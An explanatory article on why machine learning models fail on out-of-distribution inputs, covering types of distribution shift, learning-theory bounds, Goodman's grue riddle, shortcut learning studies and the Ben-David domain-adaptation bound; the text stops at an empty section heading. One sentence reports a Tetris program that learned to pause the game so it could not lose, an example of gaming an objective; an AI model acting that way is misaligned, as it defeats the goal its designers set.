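# Predicting How Machine Learning Models Fail on Unfamiliar Inputs: Theory and After-the-Fact Explanation

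## What it means to predict a failure on unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning means fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An engineer who wants software to tell cats from dogs collects photos, labels each with the correct answer, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The engineer already has the answers for those photos, so what matters is how the model does on others. Models often do well on new photos that resemble the old ones but fail, sometimes badly, on photos that differ in a way nobody thought important. Researchers can usually offer a reason after a failure, but it is harder to say whether they can predict which failures will occur and how large they will be.

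### Training distributions and departures from them

Statisticians describe a source of data by its probability distribution, which gives how often the source produces each possible pair of input and label. The training examples come from the training distribution. New data from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Strictly, these terms apply to sources rather than single items. For example, blurred photos don't amount to a shift if they are as common in the new data as in the training data, but a new camera that blurs every photo does cause one.

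There are several kinds of shift, depending on what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. 1Cademy's *Covariate Shift*, a study note on the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested only on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

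In label shift, the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. For example, a program that diagnoses flu from symptoms might be trained on summer records and used on patients in January. Flu produces the same fever and cough in both seasons, but many more of the January patients have it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

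Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. 1Cademy's *Concept Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which Americans call "pop" in some regions and "soda" in others, so a translation system with the right word for one region has the wrong word for another. People also speak of shifts over time, between environments or between groups of people, but these labels are mostly independent of the other classification, as the University of Pennsylvania's course notes *distribution shift* explain, so a shift over time can be of any kind.

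Failures under some shifts are impossible to predict. Suppose the photos stay the same but someone swaps all the labels, so that "cat" now means dog. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift* notes that no algorithm could distinguish this situation from one in which nothing had changed, since the inputs are identical. Covariate shift is more instructive for predicting failures, because the inputs change but the correct rule for labeling them does not. A model that had learned that rule would make no new mistakes, so any new mistakes come from what the model learned instead.

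### What classical learning theory guarantees

In the 1980s computer scientists worked out when success on a sample of examples carries over to fresh ones. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the best-known result, which Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Fix a hypothesis class, meaning the set of functions that the learning method can choose from, and assume that the true rule is among them. Let d be the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility: the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Draw m training examples independently from one distribution, where

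m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε))

and C is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that matches all the training labels errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution.

The reasoning is easiest to see for a class with finitely many functions. Call a function bad if it errs on more than 1% of inputs. A bad function gets each random training example right with probability below 0.99, so it matches 2,000 independent examples with probability below 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. Even if the class holds a million functions, the chance that at least one bad function matches all 2,000 examples is under 0.2%. For infinite classes, a similar argument uses the VC dimension in place of the number of functions.

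The theorem depends on training examples to rule out a function by landing on inputs where it is wrong. If a function errs only on inputs that the training distribution never produces, its error on that distribution is zero, and no number of training examples will rule it out. The theorem is still true, though it doesn't apply to the new distribution.

Modern neural networks pose a separate problem for the theorem, even on ID data. They have so many adjustable parameters, and their hypothesis classes are so flexible, that the formula would require far more examples than anyone has. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey that argues for a physics-like theory of training, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that networks generalize better than these classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

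### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example that is almost silly, which is rather the point. A network learns to tell cat photos from dog photos and ends up making very few mistakes on ID data. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training image is red. Then comes a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. Two rules that the network might have learned are "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is yellow":

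| Photo | Top-left pixel | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog, reversed if yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

Only the top two rows occur in training, and the rules agree on both. They disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel. More red-pixel photos would not help distinguish the rules, and a neural network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. One can also build intermediate rules that reverse the answer on a tenth of yellow-pixel photos, or on half. The training data are therefore compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100% on yellow-pixel photos.

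Engineers take for granted that a working image classifier will not fail in this way, so the example is a bigger problem for the classical theory, which cannot explain why.

Something similar happens with real data, where the outcome is less obvious beforehand. In the same paper, Aaronson and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on records from Texas. They varied a penalty that reduces how many of the 711 available columns a model uses. A model that used about 102 columns scored 87.5% on held-out Californians, and one that used about 702 scored 87.6% (both figures average the accuracy on high and low earners). In Texas, the first scored 86.8% and the second 77.3%. An engineer who had only the California scores would have had no reason to prefer either model and, if anything,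 would have favoured the one that did worse in Texas.

### Grue, and the need for an inductive bias

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946). He imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl on the ninety-nine days up to VE Day, the end of the war in Europe. Every marble is red, so we expect the next to be red too. Now say that a marble has property S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles have S. If they support the prediction that the next marble will be red, they seem to support equally well the prediction that it will have S, and so will not be red. Goodman added that the definition need not mention time, since singling out one particular marble creates the same problem. In image data, a yellow pixel could play the same role.

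The later and more famous version concerns emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for being more complicated than "green", because which word is more complicated depends on which words we start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, which looks just as contrived. The two languages are symmetric, so no test of form alone can pick the right one. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

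Grue has a close parallel in neural networks. Aaronson and colleagues remark that one could design a class of functions in which the pixel-reversing rule is natural to express and plain "cat or dog" is complicated, and a learner using that class would pick the reversing rule. They conclude that the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class together do not determine whether OOD generalization will succeed. It also depends on which functions the learning method favours by default. Aaronson had earlier treated grue as a question for learning theory in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

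Those defaults are the method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Anyone who predicts OOD behaviour from training data has to assume something about inductive bias, even if they don't say so. Aaronson and colleagues assume a preference for rules that depend on few features of the input. This favours "green" over "grue" because "grue" also depends on the date. Goodman could still ask who chose the features, and Aaronson and colleagues concede this point by assuming that the world comes to a learner already divided into distinguished features.

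For networks, though, the riddle is more tractable than it was for Goodman. Researchers can ask which rule a network will favour without settling which rule it ought to favour, and the answer is a fact about a physical procedure. Simon and colleagues stress that this procedure is open to inspection, since the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit and researchers can record every weight at every step. In their view, the procedure is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. If they are right, researchers might be able to calculate inductive bias from theory and check the result by experiment.

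### Three questions about an advance prediction

An advance prediction is a statement about a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour that someone commits to before anyone observes that behaviour. These predictions vary widely in how much they achieve, so it helps to ask what information the forecaster had, exactly what they predicted, and when they committed to it.

What it takes to predict a failure depends on what information the forecaster has. A forecaster with only the training data and a description of the task must foresee what training will produce, which requires a theory of inductive bias. Once the model is trained, training has already settled which of the competing rules it uses, and the forecaster can test it directly, for example by turning a pixel yellow and seeing whether the output changes. A forecaster may also have unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, as a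 hospital has scans of its current patients before it has their diagnoses. Running the model on these inputs shows its answers but not which of them are right. Predicting that requires an assumption about the world rather than the learner, because the forecaster has to rule out the case in which all the labels have flipped. If the forecaster has the labels as well, finding the failures is measurement rather than prediction.

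A prediction may be a bound ("at most 30% errors"), a number ("22% errors"), a yes or no ("it will fail on sentences longer than those in training") or a ranking ("this model will do better than that one"). A number is the easiest to refute, provided the forecaster says how close counts as correct. A bound can be true but useless, as "at most 100% errors" is. A ranking can be right even if both models fail, and whether a yes or no is right depends on what the forecaster counts as failure.

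The census experiment shows why the date of a prediction matters. Aaronson and colleagues also calculated how much each column of data differed between California and Texas, and found that the models with more than about 100 columns had begun to use columns that differed a lot. That calculation doesn't require Texan incomes, so someone could have done it before testing the models in Texas and predicted that the 102-column model would transfer better to Texas. This would have been an advance prediction in the form of a ranking. Aaronson and colleagues instead present the calculation next to the Texan scores, as an illustration, and claim only an association. The calculation also doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Between the two weakest penalties, the number of columns rises only from 701 to 702, while accuracy in Texas falls from 79.0% to 77.3%.

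### Prediction and accommodation

A post-hoc explanation of a failure is one that someone constructs after seeing the failure. In machine learning, the usual one is that the model had learned a shortcut, a property of the input that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about whether such explanations are worth less than predictions, and if so, how much less. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines the terms they use: a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design.

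William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Keynes had a point, because whether the theory or the evidence came first changes neither of them. For example, the draws used to estimate the share of black tickets in an urn also support that estimate well.

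Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer the resolution that seems most useful for machine learning, partly because they borrow the idea from statistics. Data contain noise, and a theorist who adjusts a theory until it fits everything may end up fitting the noise. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this overfitting. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* recounts, Penny Predictor builds a theory on the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator uses all the data to build hers. This difference in method doesn't matter if both arrive at the same theory, or if an outsider can inspect both theories and score each for fit against its number of adjustable parameters. But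 if the outsider does not know how the theories came about or how much freedom Penny and Annie had to adjust them, Penny's correct predictions are evidence against overfitting that Annie's fit does not provide.

Shortcut explanations tend to resemble Annie's. An image has countless properties that might have served as a shortcut, and the researcher who names one seldom reports how many others could have explained a different failure equally well. There is also no parameter count to subtract as a penalty for this flexibility. The philosopher John Worrall's analysis, as the same encyclopedia describes it, closely fits this situation. He argues that evidence used to fill in a blank in a general theory supports the completed version only if the general theory has independent support. Here the general theory is that the network relied on some unreliable feature, and the researcher uses the observed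 failure to fill in which feature it was.

A post-hoc explanation can still be true, and testing new predictions can give it better support. After a run of errors, an engineer might conclude that yellow pixels reversed the classifier's answers. The engineer can then write down two predictions: repainting those pixels red will restore the correct answers, and yellow pixels will reverse the answers on untested photos. These are advance predictions as long as the engineer hasn't already seen the results. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, consider a scientist who secretly gathers the data and then announces the result as a prediction. The scientist would have little reason to deceive people this way if accommodating known data carried as much weight as predicting new data.

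For Dellsén and most recent philosophers, whether a theory predicted a fact depends less on when the fact became known than on whether it was used to build the theory. Einstein's theory of gravity counts as having predicted the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had long known about, because Einstein seemingly did not build the theory around it. This standard is hard to apply in machine learning because researchers share the same public test sets and know the published scores, and a theorist who knows a result may adjust a theory to fit it without noticing. The date of a prediction, if others can check it, is cruder evidence than a full history of how someone arrived at a theory, but it is much easier to obtain.

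## Shortcut explanations and what they need before they can predict

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argued that seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks on unfamiliar inputs have a common cause: the network learned a rule that works on the training distribution but is not the rule people wanted. One network recognised cows in pastures but missed a cow on a beach because it relied on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

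### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example in which the candidate rules are easy to list. They trained a small network to classify pictures of stars and moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate these pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work on new pictures with the same layout, so no ID test can show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

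"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that passes in-distribution (ID) tests and fails out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. By this definition, any model that does well on ID data and fails on OOD data has learned a shortcut, so saying that it did adds nothing to the report of the failure. The explanation is informative only if it names a feature the model relied on, such as the grass behind a cow or the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

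### Building an explanation after a failure

Naming the feature convincingly takes several steps, as a recent cancer-diagnosis study shows. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One was an ordinary colour image of stained tissue. The other was an infrared image, which records how strongly the tissue absorbs light in ten wavelength bands and so carries more chemical information. Yet on patients outside the training data, the stained-tissue networks were right 83.9% of the time and the infrared networks only 76.4%.

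The researchers first checked whether the infrared images lacked necessary information. They trained a classifier on artificial pictures of stained tissue made from those images, and it reached 83.2%, so the information was there. Next they distorted one property of the test images at a time and recorded how much the outputs changed. Distorting colour (here, the mix of wavelengths) accounted for 79% of the infrared networks' total response, and distorting texture for only 1%. They then averaged each image into a single spectrum with no spatial detail and retrained. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on infrared data, compared with more than 20 points on stained tissue.

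They concluded from this that the infrared networks mostly relied on the overall spectrum and ignored shapes. The spectrum alone can classify about 83% of the training images correctly, so learning harder features would have improved training performance little.

The explanation was post-hoc so far, but it led to a prediction that Oh and colleagues could test separately. A network that in effect averages over the whole image should miss small tumours, because the surrounding tissue dilutes their signal. They found that the infrared networks did markedly worse than the stained-tissue ones when the tumour filled only a small part of the image.

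### What the account leaves open

The shortcut account is attractive because it covers many kinds of failure. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to a hiring tool that inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges, and to a Tetris program that learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour, despite having poor colour vision. Experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether something much simpler would get the same score before crediting a network with an ability such as understanding language.

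But an account that covers both a misread X-ray and a paused game of Tetris rules out very little unless it also specifies which shortcut a network will learn. Geirhos and colleagues propose that networks learn the easiest rule, but they add that ease depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) and the optimisation method, and that researchers don't understand well how these interact. In the stars and moons example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used position as a shortcut, so it would have learned something else from the same pictures. Unless someone measures ease separately from the outcome, "the network learned the easiest rule" is compatible with whatever the network learns.

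### Naming the shortcut first

Some researchers have named a shortcut in advance and built a dataset to look for it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were relying on three crude assumptions, and counted how many examples in a standard training set, MNLI, supported or contradicted each one:

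| Assumption: the first sentence implies... | Where it goes wrong | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

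Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs. The assumptions give the right answer for the first half and the wrong answer for the second. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had all scored well on MNLI's own test set, including BERT, then among the best language models. The models were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would have scored 50%. People were about equally accurate on both halves.

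This comes close to an advance prediction, and a fairly bold one, since it specified the kinds of sentence on which good models would do worse than random guessing. However, the researchers had already run a pilot study on one type of sentence, and others had reported signs of the word-overlap assumption.

Their more detailed expectations were less accurate. They expected a model that processes sentences as grammatical trees to tend to adopt the assumption about grammatical units, but their tree-based model was less prone to it than two of the other three. BERT scored 39% on one type of word-overlap sentence and 0% on another. The counts in the table correctly suggested that the models would fail, but McCoy and colleagues had no formula for converting 2,158 against 261 into an error rate. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS.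 They did not establish how many examples were needed.

### Texture or shape?

A purpose-built test can also lead researchers to the wrong shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures raised its figure to 81%.

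Standard networks seem to rely on texture in these images, but how much they do depends partly on how the images were made. The texture covered the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the effect of this by turning the backgrounds white and then gradually restoring them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background.

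In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The paper concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the outlines of parts of an object.

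The comparison is not quite fair, because by the researchers' own measurements this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling destroyed more than 80% of the shape information. Still, anyone who had taken the 2018 result to mean that smoothing would ruin ResNet-50's performance would have been wrong. A test that offers a network only two cues can show which one it favours when they conflict, but the network may depend on something else in ordinary photographs.

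### Underspecification

Models with the same ID accuracy can behave differently OOD, which is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a threat to the credibility of the field. The Californian income models, for example, scored almost identically in California but ten points apart in Texas. On some subsets of data, higher ID accuracy even correlates with lower OOD accuracy.

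Two models can differ in this way even if they share the same training program and data. Training usually starts from random weights, and McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with the same architecture but different starting weights generalised differently.

This limits what anyone can predict before training. Suppose an engineer trains a hundred cow classifiers that differ only in their starting weights. If all hundred rely on grass, the data and the training method explain why, and a good enough theory could have predicted it. If fifty rely on grass and fifty on the shape of the cow, the best possible forecast for any one of them is a 50% chance that it relies on grass. A researcher who examines just one classifier after it fails can't tell which case applies.

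### Looking for shortcuts inside a trained model

Many explanation methods try to identify the rule that a trained network has learned by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a map that highlights the most influential regions.

Steinhardt's 2022 talk *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations* reported a direct test of whether explanation methods can distinguish defective models from normal ones. The researchers built models with known defects that affected their out-of-distribution performance, such as reliance on a misleading cue. Detection rates were typically low.

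In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) set the easier task of predicting which of two language models will do better on a new dataset. Their baseline compared the models' accuracy on ten labelled examples from the new dataset, and it picked the better model 81.6% of the time on one part of HANS. A score based on explanations, designed around the shortcut that the dataset was built to expose, picked the better model 87.1% of the time. On another part of HANS, the gain was under one percentage point. Explanation scores designed without a particular shortcut in mind mostly did worse than the baseline.

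Those comparisons involved models with the same architecture. When the architectures differed, some explanation scores favored the same model nearly every time, whichever examples the researchers drew, and it was often the wrong one. The scores reflected a real difference between the models, but it had little to do with which would perform better. Singhal and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of image classifiers in which explanations failed to reveal shortcuts that users hadn't been told to look for.

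More recently, Oh and colleagues found that maps for their infrared networks overlapped with the tumour less often than maps for their stained-tissue networks. The infrared networks were in this case the worse ones, but the researchers already knew that. Together these results suggest that explanation methods are more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unsuspected one.

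### A model with two features

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzed a case simple enough to calculate everything in advance. Each example has a label Y and two features, Z and S, all of which are either +1 or −1. Z is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across distributions, while S is a shortcut feature, whose relation to the label can change. A feature whose correlation with the label is c, a number from −1 to 1, matches the label a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the time. Li writes γ for the correlation of Z with the label, and ρ_train and ρ_test for the correlation of S with the label in training and testing.

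The learner is logistic regression, which computes a score

w_Z · Z + w_S · S

and predicts the sign of the score. Training chooses the two weights to make the average of log(1 + e^(−Y · score)) small, which rewards scores that are large and have the correct sign. A ridge penalty, proportional to w_Z² + w_S², discourages large weights. If w_Z is positive and larger than w_S in size, the prediction always follows Z. If w_S is positive and the larger of the two, the prediction always follows S.

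Suppose first that Z is perfect (γ = 1) and that S is imperfectly correlated with the label in training. Li proves that training gives the shortcut a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the invariant feature gets. When the features agree, the correct label receives a score of w_Z + w_S. When they disagree, Z is right and the correct label receives w_Z − w_S. Training pushes both scores above zero, which requires w_Z to be larger than w_S. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any test distribution, even one where S always points to the wrong answer, although inspecting it would show that it relies on the shortcut.

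Now suppose that Z is imperfect and that the two features make their errors independently. Li proves that the classifier follows Z if γ is greater than ρ_train and switches entirely to S if ρ_train is greater than γ. The strength of the ridge penalty doesn't affect where the switch happens.

Take γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, the values in Li's simulations. Z is then right 77.5% of the time and S is right 90% of the time in training, which divides the training examples as follows:

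| | S right | S wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Z right | 69.75% | 7.75% |
| Z wrong | 20.25% | 2.25% |

The features disagree on 28% of examples, and S is right in 72% of those cases, so the classifier follows S. Its training error is 10%, compared with 22.5% for a classifier that follows Z. Following S is sensible given the training data, and explaining it doesn't require a special bias toward shortcuts.

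On the test distribution, following S gives an error rate of (1 − ρ_test)/2, while following Z would still give 22.5%.

| ρ_test | Error following S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | Better than following Z |
| 0.30 | 35% | Worse than following Z, better than guessing |
| −0.30 | 65% | Worse than guessing |

Whether the trained classifier succeeds or fails therefore depends on ρ_test, which isn't in the training data. If ρ_test is above 0.55, switching to the shortcut was the right decision, even though the shortcut is less reliable than it was in training.

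Li's formulas give exact error rates, which is an unusually strong form of prediction. However, they apply to an extremely simple setting, and the simulations only check the algebra. Ridge-penalised logistic regression also has a single best solution for any training data, so random starting weights don't affect the result.

### Why a perfect feature may not be enough

In Li's model, a perfect invariant feature guarantees perfect accuracy. Real image classifiers rely on backgrounds even when the object's shape is enough to identify it, so the model must leave something out. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had already asked why this happens, using the same two-feature setup, and found two answers.

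One explanation of shortcuts concerns the geometry of the data. It applies to the max-margin classifier, which finds the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. On real images, these weights have to grow as the number of examples grows, perhaps because larger datasets contain more hard cases. Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand. Separating all the animals by shape takes large weights. Using the background for most of them, and shape only for the few in unusual places, takes much smaller weights, so the max-margin classifier relies partly on the background.

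Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the unusual examples by shape, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples by shape. For a background feature that is either +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the background changes an example's score by 2w, so an example that just reached the required score of 1 crosses the decision boundary if w is above 1/2. The lower bound guarantees this when r is below 1/16, and the upper bound rules it out when r is above 2/3. For r between those values, the bounds don't determine whether the example crosses.

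The other answer concerns training time. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. At first every example has about the same influence, so the weight on the background grows in proportion to how much more often the background agrees with the label than disagrees with it. Later steps can undo this growth, but they shrink as the errors shrink. In the linear case that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the background's relative influence falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring t, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

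To isolate this effect in neural networks, they built a dataset in which an artificial cue agreed with the label half the time, then copied the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new examples to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset still did worse when the cue changed.

Another of their experiments shows that inspecting the data can miss a shortcut. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few were greenish, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Afterwards they traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody could have seen by looking at the photographs. They concluded that no single mechanism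 explains all failures of this kind, even in the simplest tasks.

### Reliable features and easy features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Explanations often conflate the two. A background might be less predictive than the animal in front of it but more available, because it covers more of the picture.

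They generated artificial data in which they could set both properties. The intended feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut somewhat less often, but they made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input. They compared how much each model relied on the shortcut with how much a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models relied on it only slightly more than optimal. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units did so to a greater degree, and deeper networks more still. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied mainly on the shortcut, even though it was less predictive.

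To explain this, they used the fact that a very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from similarities to training points. In their analysis, linear networks have no bias towards available features. Networks built from ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, respond more strongly to whichever feature has the larger value of a · μ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ is how far the feature's average for each class lies from zero, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The formula therefore implies that a ReLU network should respond more strongly to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is about 1.24 times as large as the other's.

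That is a definite claim about when an easy feature beats a reliable one, which the original shortcut account lacked. But it predicts only the direction of the bias, not its size, and the proof relies on several approximations. The experiments on depth used a scale ratio of 64, far beyond the predicted crossover, so they don't show whether the crossover occurs where predicted.

Availability is harder to determine in real photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds shown against land or water backgrounds and found that the networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They inferred from this that the background was more available than the bird. Availability inferred this way can't explain the reliance, because the reliance is the only evidence for it. They avoided this circularity in a second set of tests by enlarging the birds, removing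 patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change should have made the background less available, and each improved accuracy on birds against unusual backgrounds.

### What to measure before making a prediction

Li's formulas give a forecast as soon as γ, ρ_train and ρ_test are known. In a real application, listing the features is harder. A forecaster can measure only the features that someone has thought of, and the tinted cats and dogs show that the important one may be invisible. Some benchmarks label groups such as waterbirds on land, but *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that these labels don't capture all the misleading correlations in the data. Software may help extend the list. Steinhardt described a language model that generates text explaining how two datasets differ, and the researchers used it to find shortcuts and to construct a shift that lowered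 a model's accuracy.

For each feature on the list, the forecaster needs to know how often it agrees with the label in training, and how often it is right when it disagrees with the intended feature. Simple counts can mislead. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 MNLI examples that contradict the word-overlap assumption have a negation in the first sentence that is missing from the second. A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the word-overlap shortcut.

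Before seeing what the network does, the forecaster also needs to measure how easy each feature is to learn. One candidate measure, which Hermann and colleagues describe from earlier work, is how easily a linear rule can extract the feature from the untrained network. When two features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that was easier to extract. Depth, training time and starting weights can all change the result, so the forecaster should specify these too, along with whether the forecast covers a single trained network or the average of many.

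The remaining unknown is ρ_test, the shortcut's correlation with the label in the new distribution. Measuring it directly requires labels, but in Li's model a forecaster can infer it from how often the two features agree, which can be counted without labels. If the features err independently, they agree on a fraction (1 + γ · ρ_test)/2 of examples. In the worked case, they agree on 72% of training examples. If they agreed on about 69% of the new ones, ρ_test would be 0.70 and the forecast error 15%. If they agreed on only about 42%, ρ_test would be −0.30 and the forecast error 65%. This calculation works only if the forecaster has correctly identified the invariant feature. If Z had also become less reliable, the same agreement rate would correspond to a different error rate.

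## Worst-case bounds on error under a changed distribution

The forecast in Li's two-feature model works only if someone has already listed the features that matter. Learning theorists have tried to do without the list. They prove an upper limit, called a generalization bound, on the error of any rule a network could have learned, and work out how far that limit rises when the distribution changes.

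### The Ben-David bound

The best-known limit of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users and then goes to a new user. For every function h in the hypothesis class, they prove that

error of h on new data ≤ error of h on the training distribution + ½D + λ.

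Held-out email from the original users gives a good estimate of the error on the training distribution.

D is the divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ relative to the hypothesis class. Any two functions in the class disagree on some fraction of the old email and some fraction of the new email. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of functions, is ½D. The fractions don't depend on the correct labels, so unlabelled email is enough to measure them.

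λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single function in the class achieves. If λ is large, no function suits both the old users and the new one, and training on old email can't be expected to produce one. Measuring λ requires labels from the new user, so in practice people assume that it is small.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. If h errs on a new email, either h* errs on it too, or h and h* disagree about it. So h's error rate on new email is at most h*'s error rate on new email plus the rate at which they disagree on it. By the definition of D, this disagreement rate is at most ½D higher than on old email. h and h* can disagree about an old email only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates on old email. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if a filter errs on 5% of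 old email, ½D is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the filter errs on at most 19% of the new user's email.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence D by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimate. They note that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most hypothesis classes, so practitioners use a good one instead. If a better classifier exists, the estimate of D is too low, and the model's error on new inputs may exceed the calculated bound.

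The estimate also needs an allowance for sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension of the class. For "yes below a threshold, no above it" rules, the VC dimension is 1, because they can label one point either way but can't label two points "no, yes" from left to right. For linear classifiers with n features, it is n + 1. With 99 features and a million unlabelled examples from each distribution, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 22 percentage points, and any actual difference between the distributions adds to that.

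### How one pixel makes the bound vacuous

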